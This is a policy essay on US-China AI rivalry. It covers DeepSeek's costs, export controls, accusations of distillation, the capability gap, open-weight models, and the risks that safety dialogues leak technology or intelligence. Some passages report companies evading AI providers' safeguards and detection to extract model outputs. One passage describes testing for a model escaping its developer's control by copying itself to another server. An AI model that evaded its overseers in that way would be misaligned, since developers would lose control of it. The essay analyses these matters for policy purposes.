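DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025. It made R1 by training V3 further, rewarding it for correct answers to problems it worked through step by step. The company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American high school students, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek updated V3 in March, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September.

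The $6 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had spent training V3 and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It later did the same for R1:

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training of V3 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training V3 to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final adjustments to V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
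| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The cost DeepSeek reported for V3 is roughly what it takes to train a model once the method has been worked out. DeepSeek said openly that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments, which can take a lot of time and computing power. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model, reports how long training took rather than relying on a single dollar figure, which gives a poor idea of the resources involved. The model's developers had to run repeated experiments to find the right settings, and unstable equipment stretched some of that work over several days.

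A cost estimate based on assumed rent also leaves out how many chips a company must have. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. If the reports are right, he writes, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American developers.

### Why markets and Washington reacted

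In late January DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store, NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Investors presumably reasoned that if a good model needs so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Amodei found the fall baffling. In his experience, when training gets cheaper, developers spend at least as much as before and get a better model.

Amodei also thought the low cost was about what people should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year. V3's American rivals were roughly a year old, so matching them should have cost about a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse, which he counted as another factor of two, so on the normal trend it should have cost about an eighth as much. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions, training the comparable Claude 3.5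 Sonnet, so $6 million for V3 was unremarkable. Amodei did think it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to achieve the expected cost reduction.

Amodei runs a competitor, and outsiders can't check what Anthropic spent. But his main point, that the $6 million covers one model and not the research behind it, is in DeepSeek's own report.

American officials were also alarmed because export controls were supposed to hold China back. DeepSeek said it had trained its models mainly on a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so officials had to ask whether the controls had failed or had only come too late.

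### The hawks' conclusions

Amodei concluded that the export controls mattered more than ever. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but not $100 billion worth. If the controls worked, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If the controls failed, China would have it too and might put more of its talent and money into military uses.

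Nobody has really tested Amodei's argument, because he was writing about well-enforced controls. In a second report in the spring of 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described how leaky the actual controls were. In January 2026 the Commerce Department had begun to consider licensing sales of the H200, a powerful older Nvidia chip, to China. ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 newer chips in Malaysia, which the rules allowed because the chips never entered China.

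Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted to cut nearly all ties with China on AI. On January 29, 2025, he introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. It would also forbid Americans to do AI research with Chinese universities, companies or government bodies, or to send them or receive from them any "information relating to research" on AI. Fines would reach $1 million for a person and $100 million for an organization.

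The ban on passing information matters most for engagement, because the bill makes no exception for safety research. Tsinghua University would count as a forbidden partner. In February 2025, a few weeks after Hawley introduced the bill, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams met and worked on shared terms for AI risks. If the bill had been law, a prosecutor could plausibly have charged the Americans.

Supporters of American leadership criticized the bill too. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned that the bill could hurt the technical dominance it was meant to protect. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation, lists no action since.

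*DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2025, took a position between Amodei's and Hawley's. It called the company a profound threat to national security and accused it of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers, and probably copying American models. Its two main recommendations were wider and better-enforced export controls and preparations for a sudden Chinese advance, neither of which involved talking to Beijing.

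### The advocates' conclusion

Advocates of engagement could cite the same facts. Their premise that neither country can prevent a disaster alone became more convincing once a Chinese company with fewer chips had built models months behind the best American ones. Fewer Americans had taken Chinese models seriously in 2024.

People's conclusions depended largely on how they explained DeepSeek's success. Washington may be able to widen the gap again if the company relied on American chips and copied American models, but the government can do much less about good engineers with good ideas. Amodei, who wants tighter controls, credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" and very talented engineers, but also pointed out that it had plenty of American chips.

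### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use on their own models. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and published the results. Two of the six started from Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. The dispute is about companies that get a rival's answers by breaking its terms of service.

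OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and the committee judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied American models this way. DeepSeek denied part of this. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages used to train V3 would have included some text written by AI.

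One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, couldn't be certain but thought that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 made the denial plausible. Those attempts suggest that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's answers, but they don't rule out that it used them, and DeepSeek has not published its training data.

The evidence about later conduct is stronger. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its six smaller models, so the exchanges could have made a real difference if most of the answers were usable. OpenAI said that most of the distillation it had detected seemed to come from China. Google also reported a sharp rise in such attacks, though not only from China. All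 three companies would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors, but they run the systems and can best see what happened.

The House committee's second report also describes a market for resold access to American models. Some Chinese resellers pass customers' questions to the models through accounts that hide who is asking, and one advertises the service for distillation. This weakens the argument that DeepSeek's releases are a reason to reduce contact with China. A company needs accounts to distill a model, and it doesn't get them from dialogues between experts. Canceling a dialogue would therefore not slow the company down, but better checks on customers might.

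### Kimi K3 and the same argument again

The dispute returned in July 2026, when Moonshot, a Beijing company, introduced a model called Kimi K3. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build it. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, which the United States bars Chinese companies from buying, and had used more of them in Thailand.

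Kratsios distinguished covert copying from legitimate distillation, but Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers complained about a lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House.

That spring the House committee had already recommended that Congress direct the Commerce Department to evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. Companies on the list can't buy controlled American technology without a license. The department had listed Zhipu in January 2025, which may have slowed the company down but evidently didn't stop it from releasing GLM-5.2, one of the most capable open-weight models in the world, 17 months later.

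The administration also considered acting against Chinese open-weight models in general. The Center for American Progress reports that American technology companies objected strongly, and that by September the government had taken no such step. That month the government accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but it still held talks with Beijing afterward. So the accusations didn't bring the reduction in contact that Hawley would have wanted. With November's new chip restrictions, the policy looks more like McGuire's combination of narrow talks and heavy pressure.

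### Mallaby's bargain

In April, three months before K3, the writer Sebastian Mallaby had drawn the opposite conclusion in a New York Times column, summarized in Newser's *Op-Ed* (2026). After a reporting trip to four Chinese cities, he wrote that Chinese companies had got around the chip controls by renting data centers abroad, combining older chips and quickly copying American advances. He argued that since Washington couldn't stop China from building powerful AI, it should give up the controls in exchange for a joint strategy, modeled on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

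Kratsios's charges against Moonshot, if true, fit Mallaby's description of the controls well. But if the controls barely slow China down, Beijing has little reason to offer much for their removal, which is a problem for Mallaby's bargain. If Beijing would offer a lot, the controls must be working, and Washington would be giving up something valuable. McGuire notes that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called American controls the biggest constraint on their AI development, which suggests the controls are working. Mallaby could answer that the controls make China spend more money and effort without changing the outcome. A trade might then suit both sides, but Beijing would probably offer less than a serious safety agreement requires.

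The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is a useful comparison. Under it, the recognized nuclear powers promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else. The closest equivalent for AI would be a promise not to publish the weights of dangerous models. China would give up more, because its developers rely on open release much more than the leading American ones do. Singer and Sheehan also want to work with Beijing, but neither would trade chips for safety promises as Mallaby would, so his position is a minority one even among advocates of engagement.

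### How large is the gap?

Estimates of the capability gap range from a few months to about a year:

| Who | When | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | 7–10 months | V3 compared with American models, by when developers trained them |
| An unnamed American executive quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP | April 2025 | About 3 months | None given |
| Bessent | April 2026 | 3–6 months | A public remark |
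| Amodei | April 2026 | 6–12 months | A forecast of when Chinese developers might match Mythos |
| McGuire | May 2026 | 8 months | None given |

These people weren't all measuring the same thing. A common way to measure the gap is to take a Chinese model's score on a test, find the first American model that did as well, and count the months between the two models. The result depends heavily on the test, as DeepSeek's own results for R1 show. On the mathematics competition, R1 slightly beat a version of o1 dated December 17, 2024, so the gap was about five weeks at most. On a test of short factual questions, R1 answered 30.1% correctly, while a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, eight months older than R1, answered 38.2%.

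Estimates of the American lead also depend on which dates are used. Amodei counted from when developers trained their models, but outsiders usually have to count from release, and the most capable American models may not be public. A comparison of publicly available models in April 2026 would have left out Mythos and underestimated the American lead.

Distillation makes the gap harder to interpret. If Kratsios is right about K3, its scores partly reflect what Anthropic can do, and they understate how far behind China is in its ability to advance on its own. Training on the answers of a rival's model can help a company follow closely, but it doesn't obviously help the company overtake that rival.

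People on both sides also have reason to cite a small number. Hawks can use one to argue that the controls need tightening, and Mallaby uses one to argue that they are futile. McGuire's estimate of eight months falls between the extremes and is a reasonable working figure, but he doesn't explain how he got it.

McGuire also predicts that much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He says AI models double in capability every four months. By his figures, American models are now about four times as capable as Chinese ones, and a two-year lead would make them 64 times as capable. Capability has no agreed unit, so those multiples mean little in themselves, but they show why he thinks Beijing would negotiate differently if it were that far behind.

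### What open weights change

R1's license lets people use and modify the model almost without restriction, and by September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. If American and Chinese officials had agreed that month that R1 was too dangerous, deleting DeepSeek's own copy would have changed almost nothing. The March version of V3 leaves safety enforcement to whoever runs it, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models, and a criminal group will not enforce it.

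Hawley's bill would ban imports, making it illegal for Americans to download models such as R1, according to TechInformed (2025). The ban would mainly stop people who obey the law. It would not stop a criminal group abroad from using a Chinese model to attack an American bank, and it would prevent the bank's defenders from using the same models.

Talks come too late for models that developers have already released, but they could still affect the next ones. The capability gap gives a rough idea of how much time there is. If Chinese developers trail by eight months and publish their best models, any dangerous capability that an American company restricts will be available to everyone about eight months later. For Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, that would be December 2026. The delay could be shorter or longer for any particular capability, and a Chinese developer could decide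 not to publish.

Advocates would like to influence that decision, and companies struggle to coordinate it by themselves. A developer that holds back a dangerous model achieves little if another releases a similar one a month later. This is an argument for involving governments, which can set the same rule for all of their developers. It applies to Washington as well, since American companies also publish open-weight models, even if the leading ones keep their best models closed.

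The usual pace of diplomacy is a serious objection. The two governments let 28 months pass between their first and second official talks on AI, and Chinese developers could close an eight-month gap three times in that period. Negotiating a list of dangerous models would be hopeless at that speed. A standing test that developers run before each release would have a better chance, because the governments could agree on it once and apply it to future models. But MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep open-source policy out of the talks, and neither government's public account of the new dialogue mentions open weights.

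## Do talks leak technology or intelligence, and to whom?

A standing test for dangerous abilities might persuade a Chinese developer to hold back a model. But to agree on one, American experts would have to explain something about how they test, and critics fear this would help China build the ability the test looks for. Delegates could also give away American plans or meet people who want to recruit them, but the same meetings let Americans learn about China.

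### How a conversation could leak

Tests for dangerous abilities are the clearest case of safety work that could leak technology. An evaluator checking whether a model can help with a cyberattack uses carefully chosen prompts or extra training to get its best performance, because a model that does badly on a careless test may still be dangerous. An attacker could use the same prompts and training. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a four-word prompt that significantly improved results on many tasks. A developer who wants a model to have the tested ability could also use the test's scores to track progress.

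Some safety methods make models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes the model less harmful, but also more likely to do whatever its owner wants. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that the method can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. Research into the inner workings of models has also inspired a few designs that are more efficient, which would particularly help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

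Delegates can reveal sensitive information without describing any technology. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, imagine participants who keep stressing the danger of AI-designed bioweapons. Their counterparts might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that someone has seen a model become good at designing them. They might draw a similar conclusion on learning that a company has started testing for an ability or has suddenly tightened its security. A rival could use such hints to find a weak point, or might act more boldly because it is less uncertain about what it faces.

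Chinese intelligence could also try to recruit delegates. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that Chinese officers pose online as consultants, human resources staff or think tank employees (Eisenman 2026). Axios' *Chinese Communist Party think tank staffer offered to pay for sources* (2020) describes a LinkedIn approach that seemed meant to gather information about how Washington makes its China policy. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who passed defense documents to China, was recruited by someone who claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. The Washington Free Beacon's *Brookings Institution Partnered With Shanghai Policy Center Under Scrutiny for Spying* reports that the FBI believes Chinese officials use the academy for cover identities and its employees to spot potential spies. Brookings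 has partnered with the academy, but its AI dialogue is with Tsinghua.

All these approaches began online, so avoiding conferences wouldn't have prevented them. Still, dialogues make recruitment easier by bringing well-connected people together and giving them a reason to stay in touch. *International AI safety dialogues*, a 2023 guide for organizers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends shared meals and excursions to build trust, which would presumably also help an intelligence officer win delegates' trust. Guest and Williams leave espionage against delegates out of their analysis and ask others to study it.

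The IAPS guide also warns that an expert who convinces a delegate that AI could cause a catastrophe also convinces the delegate that AI will be powerful, and some people react by wanting it sooner. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because after Mythos, officials in Beijing don't need American experts to tell them that AI is powerful.

### Which areas leak least

Bucknall and colleagues judge possible areas of cooperation by four dangers:

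- The work could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help a rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then compare four areas of technical work:

| Area | Judgment | Main reason | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
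| Verification methods | Less challenging | They check claims that a developer has already made | Inspectors learn how a data center protects itself, or a rival builds in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | Less challenging | They write down what both sides already know | Governments bend the standards to favor their own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | More challenging | Computers and software for safety research can serve other purposes | A partner misuses the computers or tampers with the software |
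| Evaluations | More challenging | Ways to draw out a model's best performance can also improve it | Joint tests give outsiders access to models and testing systems |

The reasoning about verification depends on the difference between discovering something and confirming it. An investigator who asks what data a company used to train a model may learn a secret. Verification can be limited to checking whether the company used the data it says it used. Similarly, members of the Open Skies Treaty could fly over each other's territory and take pictures, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

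R Street and McGuire both object to agreements because nobody can verify them. Joint research on verification might eventually weaken that objection while leaking relatively little. It would still leak some information, since a device that monitors AI chips, for instance, may require detailed knowledge of how those chips work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws, so that a hidden backdoor is more likely to be discovered.

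The paper's unfavorable judgment of evaluations is awkward for advocates of engagement. Singer, who co-wrote it, and Sheehan would both begin with testing methods, and Bessent expects the new dialogue to cover them. The paper doesn't advise against sharing evaluations, and it notes that a test for false or biased answers is fairly safe to share, but such a test does nothing to prevent a pandemic.

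Guest and Williams distinguish offensive abilities, such as knowing how to make a bioweapon, from abilities that help a model evade its developer, such as copying itself onto another server. A government could use the first kind against its enemies, but would gain little from a model that escapes its developer's control. So American experts could share tests for loss of control more freely than tests for misuse. Even tests for loss of control carry some risk, since a good method for measuring how well a model acts on its own could help a developer build better agents.

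Several of the 2025 paper's authors have an interest in dialogues continuing. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, the organization behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Yoshua Bengio, another author, helped found those dialogues. Their argument doesn't rely on private information, though, so a skeptic can check each step. A bigger limitation is that they assess the dangers of cooperation in each area but leave the benefits for later research, so an area could be safe to discuss because it hardly matters.

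### RAND's caution and Sheehan's test

RAND had been more cautious three months earlier. It thought it might be safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss how each country manages risk. Officials could compare their risk frameworks, define red lines, or discuss commitments to take specific measures if a model shows certain capabilities. They could also exchange lessons about running a safety institute and reporting incidents. RAND thought Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it.

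RAND's historical model is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away anything about the weapons. RAND adds that experts from the two countries already knew each other, and that a lack of such contact later made it harder to share the locks with China and Pakistan. RAND therefore wants American and Chinese experts to meet now, even if they share little at first.

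The locks also illustrate a problem with sharing safety technology. American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness once it had better control over them. Similarly, a Chinese commander might refuse to use an unreliable AI system but accept one that was somewhat safer but still not safe enough.

Under Sheehan's test, a technique that makes models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is probably worth giving even to an adversary. The test doesn't address RAND's worry about readiness, because the safety improvement is what encourages people to take more risks. If models double in capability every four months, as McGuire estimates, American developers make a 2 percent gain in roughly three and a half days. An eight-month lead could remain after quite a few leaks of that size. The hard cases are methods like human feedback, which make a model much safer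 and much more useful at once.

RAND partly accepts the reply that Chinese researchers would soon discover the same techniques themselves. It still thinks a few months could matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up. But Sheehan notes that the next breakthrough in testing or safety may come from China, in which case Americans would want the exchange to be open.

### The Westinghouse case

In Force Distance Times, de la Bruyère and Picarsic give a nuclear reactor as their first example of cooperation going wrong. In 2006 China signed a technology agreement with the United States that put the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse, at the center of its nuclear program. Over the following decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and personal data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

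The alleged theft is well documented. In the US Department of Justice (2014) indictment, prosecutors accused members of a Chinese army unit of hacking Westinghouse and other American organizations. They allege that an officer named Sun stole designs for a Westinghouse reactor's pipes and pipe supports in 2010. Westinghouse was then building four of these reactors in China and negotiating further terms with a Chinese state company. Prosecutors also said the designs would save a competitor research costs.

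But China bought much of the technology. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016) reports that Westinghouse agreed to transfer a significant portion of its intellectual property as a condition of the sale. A Forbes article reposted on Time.Graphics says Westinghouse handed over 75,000 documents in 2010. SecurityWeek questioned why China would need to steal technology that Westinghouse had already agreed to sell. Perhaps the contract left out the parts the hackers took. Either way, the sale probably did more than the hacking to create a Chinese competitor.

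The Westinghouse case is mainly about commercial technology transfer. Delegates at an AI safety meeting aren't selling anything, and no contract obliges them to teach the other side how to build a product. The case would be a much closer precedent for a joint laboratory or a shared computing center, which Bucknall and colleagues also consider more challenging.

The hackers described in the indictment went after Westinghouse during a negotiation and stole executives' emails. According to the indictment, internal messages like these could reveal a company's strategy and weaknesses to an adversary. American officials preparing for AI talks should expect similar attention, though they would interest Chinese hackers even if the talks were canceled.

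De la Bruyère and Picarsic cite no leak from an AI safety dialogue. They were writing in March 2024, two months before the Geneva meeting, but experts had been holding unofficial dialogues since 2019. RAND, Guest and Williams, and Bucknall and colleagues also discuss leaks as a possibility without describing one from such a dialogue. This is only modestly reassuring, because a careless remark doesn't leave the traces that a stolen file can leave in a computer's records, and neither the person who made it nor the person who used it has a reason to tell anyone.

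### How technology usually gets to China

Documented cases more often involve people with direct access to files. The South China Morning Post's *US accuses China General Nuclear Power Corp of pushing American experts* reports that several consultants told the FBI that a Chinese state company had pressed American nuclear consultants for years to hand over secret documents, and sometimes got them. The company rejected the accusations. One interviewee had helped transfer the AP1000 technology for Westinghouse before becoming a consultant. He asked the agents why commercial work was a problem, the Post-Gazette reported. After years of legal transfers, he may not have known where the limit was.

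Employees can also take files. The US Department of Justice accused a General Electric engineer of stealing design models, drawings and material specifications for the company's turbines. In AI, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) requires neither an insider nor a hacker.

Legal contact probably carries more knowledge than official talks do. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that since 2017 China has been the largest foreign partner of Americans who publish on AI safety. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and China benefited when the laboratory's first director later founded a Chinese AI company. But in 2015 the laboratory also introduced a way to train much deeper neural networks, which advanced AI research around the world.

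A two-day meeting can convey a few ideas, far less than some other channels have carried. Westinghouse reportedly handed over 75,000 documents, and distillation campaigns have involved millions of exchanges. One idea can be valuable, as "think step by step" was, but a Chinese researcher could read about that one in a published paper. Talks would add to the danger mainly when a delegate knows something important and unpublished and explains it well enough for someone else to use.

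### What Washington learns

Some former American officials think talks give the United States useful information about China. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that Washington learns through talks where China is going with AI and what has worked or failed. According to Chow, Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

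If American delegates can learn about Chinese weaknesses from a safety discussion, Chinese delegates can also learn about American ones, as hawks argue. Beijing can also read Chu's remarks and might respond by sending delegates who know little or say little.

Which side gains more probably depends on the subject. American developers have more experience testing frontier models for extreme risks, so a technical exchange is likely to teach the Chinese side more. American companies and officials publish a great deal, while outsiders find Chinese policymaking much harder to follow, so a conversation about who in Beijing decides whether to release a model could teach the Americans more. *Whispering advice roaring praises* (2024), a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, still finds contact with Chinese think tanks valuable, provided visitors understand those institutions' place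 in the political system. It also reports that open discussion with officials has become rarer.

IAPS expects Chinese participants, on average, to have closer ties to their government than American participants have to theirs. Beijing is therefore more likely to hear what Americans say, but Chinese participants' remarks also reveal more about official thinking if they are candid. Their candor is in some doubt, because nobody answered a question about military AI at the 2025 Brookings event.

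Delegates may also mislead each other. Guest and Williams warn that a participant might hint at an impressive secret project, and that nobody can check such a claim during a meeting. If American officials believed it, they might race against an ability that China didn't have. Guest and Williams suggest that debriefing participants afterwards could help correct false impressions.

Chu's reported remarks don't include an example of something Washington learned this way, and the hawks don't give an example of a leak. Intelligence agencies would have reason to keep either kind secret.

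### What the safeguards cost

Guest and Williams propose limiting talks to topics that participants can discuss without revealing secrets, such as regulation, red lines, lessons from audits, and public research. Some technical work also qualifies, including ways to detect abnormal model behavior. They admit that conversations about risks might be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased models. Those models matter most in 2026, because companies have released some of their most capable models only to selected partners.

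The cost is easier to see with one hypothetical discussion, about testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The American side could stop at any of these levels:

| What the Americans explain | How it helps the Chinese side | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| That developers test for this before release | Officials can ask whether Chinese developers do too | Almost nothing, since American developers publish it |
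| Which results would delay a release | They can compare the threshold with their own | Perhaps a hint about how close American models are |
| How evaluators organize the test, and common mistakes | Chinese developers can run a better test | Some expertise, with little of it about pathogens |
| The questions, answers and prompts | Chinese developers can run the same test | Dangerous knowledge, and material for training the ability |

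RAND would keep talks near the top level. Sheehan would go to lower levels if the safety benefit justified it, and otherwise keep the discussion general. Singer would stop before the last level. Much of the practical benefit comes at the third level, where a competent but inexperienced team could learn why its test had missed something.

Organizers also have to choose between conflicting safeguards. RAND prefers nontechnical subjects because discussing them leaks less. IAPS recommends including technical discussions because scientists find it easier to solve a problem together than to argue about policy. Meetings with no technical content also attract diplomats, which Americans complained about in Geneva.

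Avoiding sensitive subjects can make talks safer but leave little of substance to discuss. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* looks for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese documents and sets aside topics that would be too sensitive. This should keep the talks civil, but it may exclude some topics that are sensitive because they are important.

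A small survey suggests that talks do leak technology or intelligence. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six people involved in AI safety or unofficial dialogues to rate twelve topics by their value and the chance of progress. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors were among the highest rated. Detailed tests in these fields are among the riskiest to share. Kimmel would start with low-risk information and build gradually to technical cooperation. That limits what either side can lose in the first meetings, but it also postpones the discussions most likely to improve a Chinese developer's tests.

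## Does Beijing want talks for safety, or for prestige and access to chips?

Critics think Beijing gains too much from the talks, even if no delegate gives away a secret. One charge is that the talks are useful propaganda for Beijing, because they present China as a responsible equal of the United States and help it shape global rules. Another is that Beijing offers to cooperate on safety only to get export controls loosened. The two charges are independent, and the evidence for them is quite different.

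### How Beijing has used the talks

After the May summit, China's Foreign Ministry described China and the United States as two major AI powers that need to work together on developing and governing the technology. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary by three research assistants in Shanghai, went further and concluded that Washington had publicly treated China as a peer for the first time. It based this mainly on Bessent's reference to "two AI superpowers", though he had also said the Chinese were substantially behind.

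Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks recognition of this kind was one of Xi's main aims. Her article *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of the summit. The White House listed aircraft orders and farm sales, while Beijing emphasized "strategic stability". Both sides used that phrase, but Chinese officials took it to include respect for China's position on Taiwan. If Liu is right, Xi did gain something, but from the whole summit, of which AI was a small part.

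By July the tone in China was more boastful. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was winning. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, wrote, "The United States' panic makes sense." Chinese diplomats were more careful. Before the May summit, Ambassador Xie Feng had urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off", according to aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety.

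Some Chinese commentators were suspicious of the talks, though, which would be odd if the talks were simply a concession to China. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, thought Trump wanted an easy political success before the midterm elections. American critics accuse Xi of much the same thing.

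### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious attempt to shape global rules is the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), 29 countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026. Its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization as an effort to shape AI governance outside the United Nations system. Xi also promised 5,000 training places over five years, mostly to win goodwill in poorer countries.

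Chinese state media played up WAICO's creation. Xinhua headlined one report *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023.

The talks with Washington probably contributed little to this. The 29 countries signed two months before American and Chinese officials first met in New York. The two governments had announced the talks in May, which could have made China look more important to some members, but the published accounts don't connect any country's decision to the announcement. The founders named in those accounts include no members of the G7, the group of large rich democracies whose support would be the clearest sign that Beijing was winning over America's allies.

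Talking to Washington may even make WAICO harder to promote, because Beijing tells developing countries that everyone deserves a say while welcoming private talks between two superpowers. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Liu notes that other governments already worry about Washington and Beijing making decisions without them.

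Beijing hasn't gained American support for global rules either. On November 19, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety while Trump spoke against global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The contrast may well have made Xi look like the more responsible leader, but it came from Trump's position on regulation, which he could have stated without any talks. If Washington had refused to meet, Chinese diplomats could also have said that the Americans wouldn't even discuss safety.

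Critics are right that Beijing uses the talks for propaganda, but the measurable gain is small. The propaganda would matter more if Washington gave something up to keep the talks going, such as its chip controls.

### Has Beijing offered safety in return for chips?

Chinese officials repeatedly say they want the controls lifted. In June, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices" and end discriminatory measures, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In November, after Washington restricted chips in overseas data centers, the Foreign Ministry said the new rule went against understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

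None of these complaints about chips came with an offer on safety. The Foreign Ministry came closest to connecting the two by suggesting that the rule went against what the leaders had agreed, but those understandings also covered tariffs and trade. Unofficial writers are more direct. Chen lists access to technology and looser export controls among the things China "truly cares about" in the talks. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI dialogues. If Chinese negotiators think the same way, they may hold back on safety until they see progress on chips, without ever proposing an exchange.

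Beijing also has more tempting things to offer Trump. The White House said that at the May summit Beijing agreed to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year and approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. Liu warns that Beijing could use the new Board of Investment, a forum for the two governments, to ask for looser restrictions in return for purchases. An administration that opposes strong AI regulation would probably value soybean sales more than a Chinese promise to test models.

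The strongest sign of a link between the AI talks and chip access is that the New York dialogue on AI took place within trade talks, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms. That setting makes it easy for a negotiator to raise chips alongside AI.

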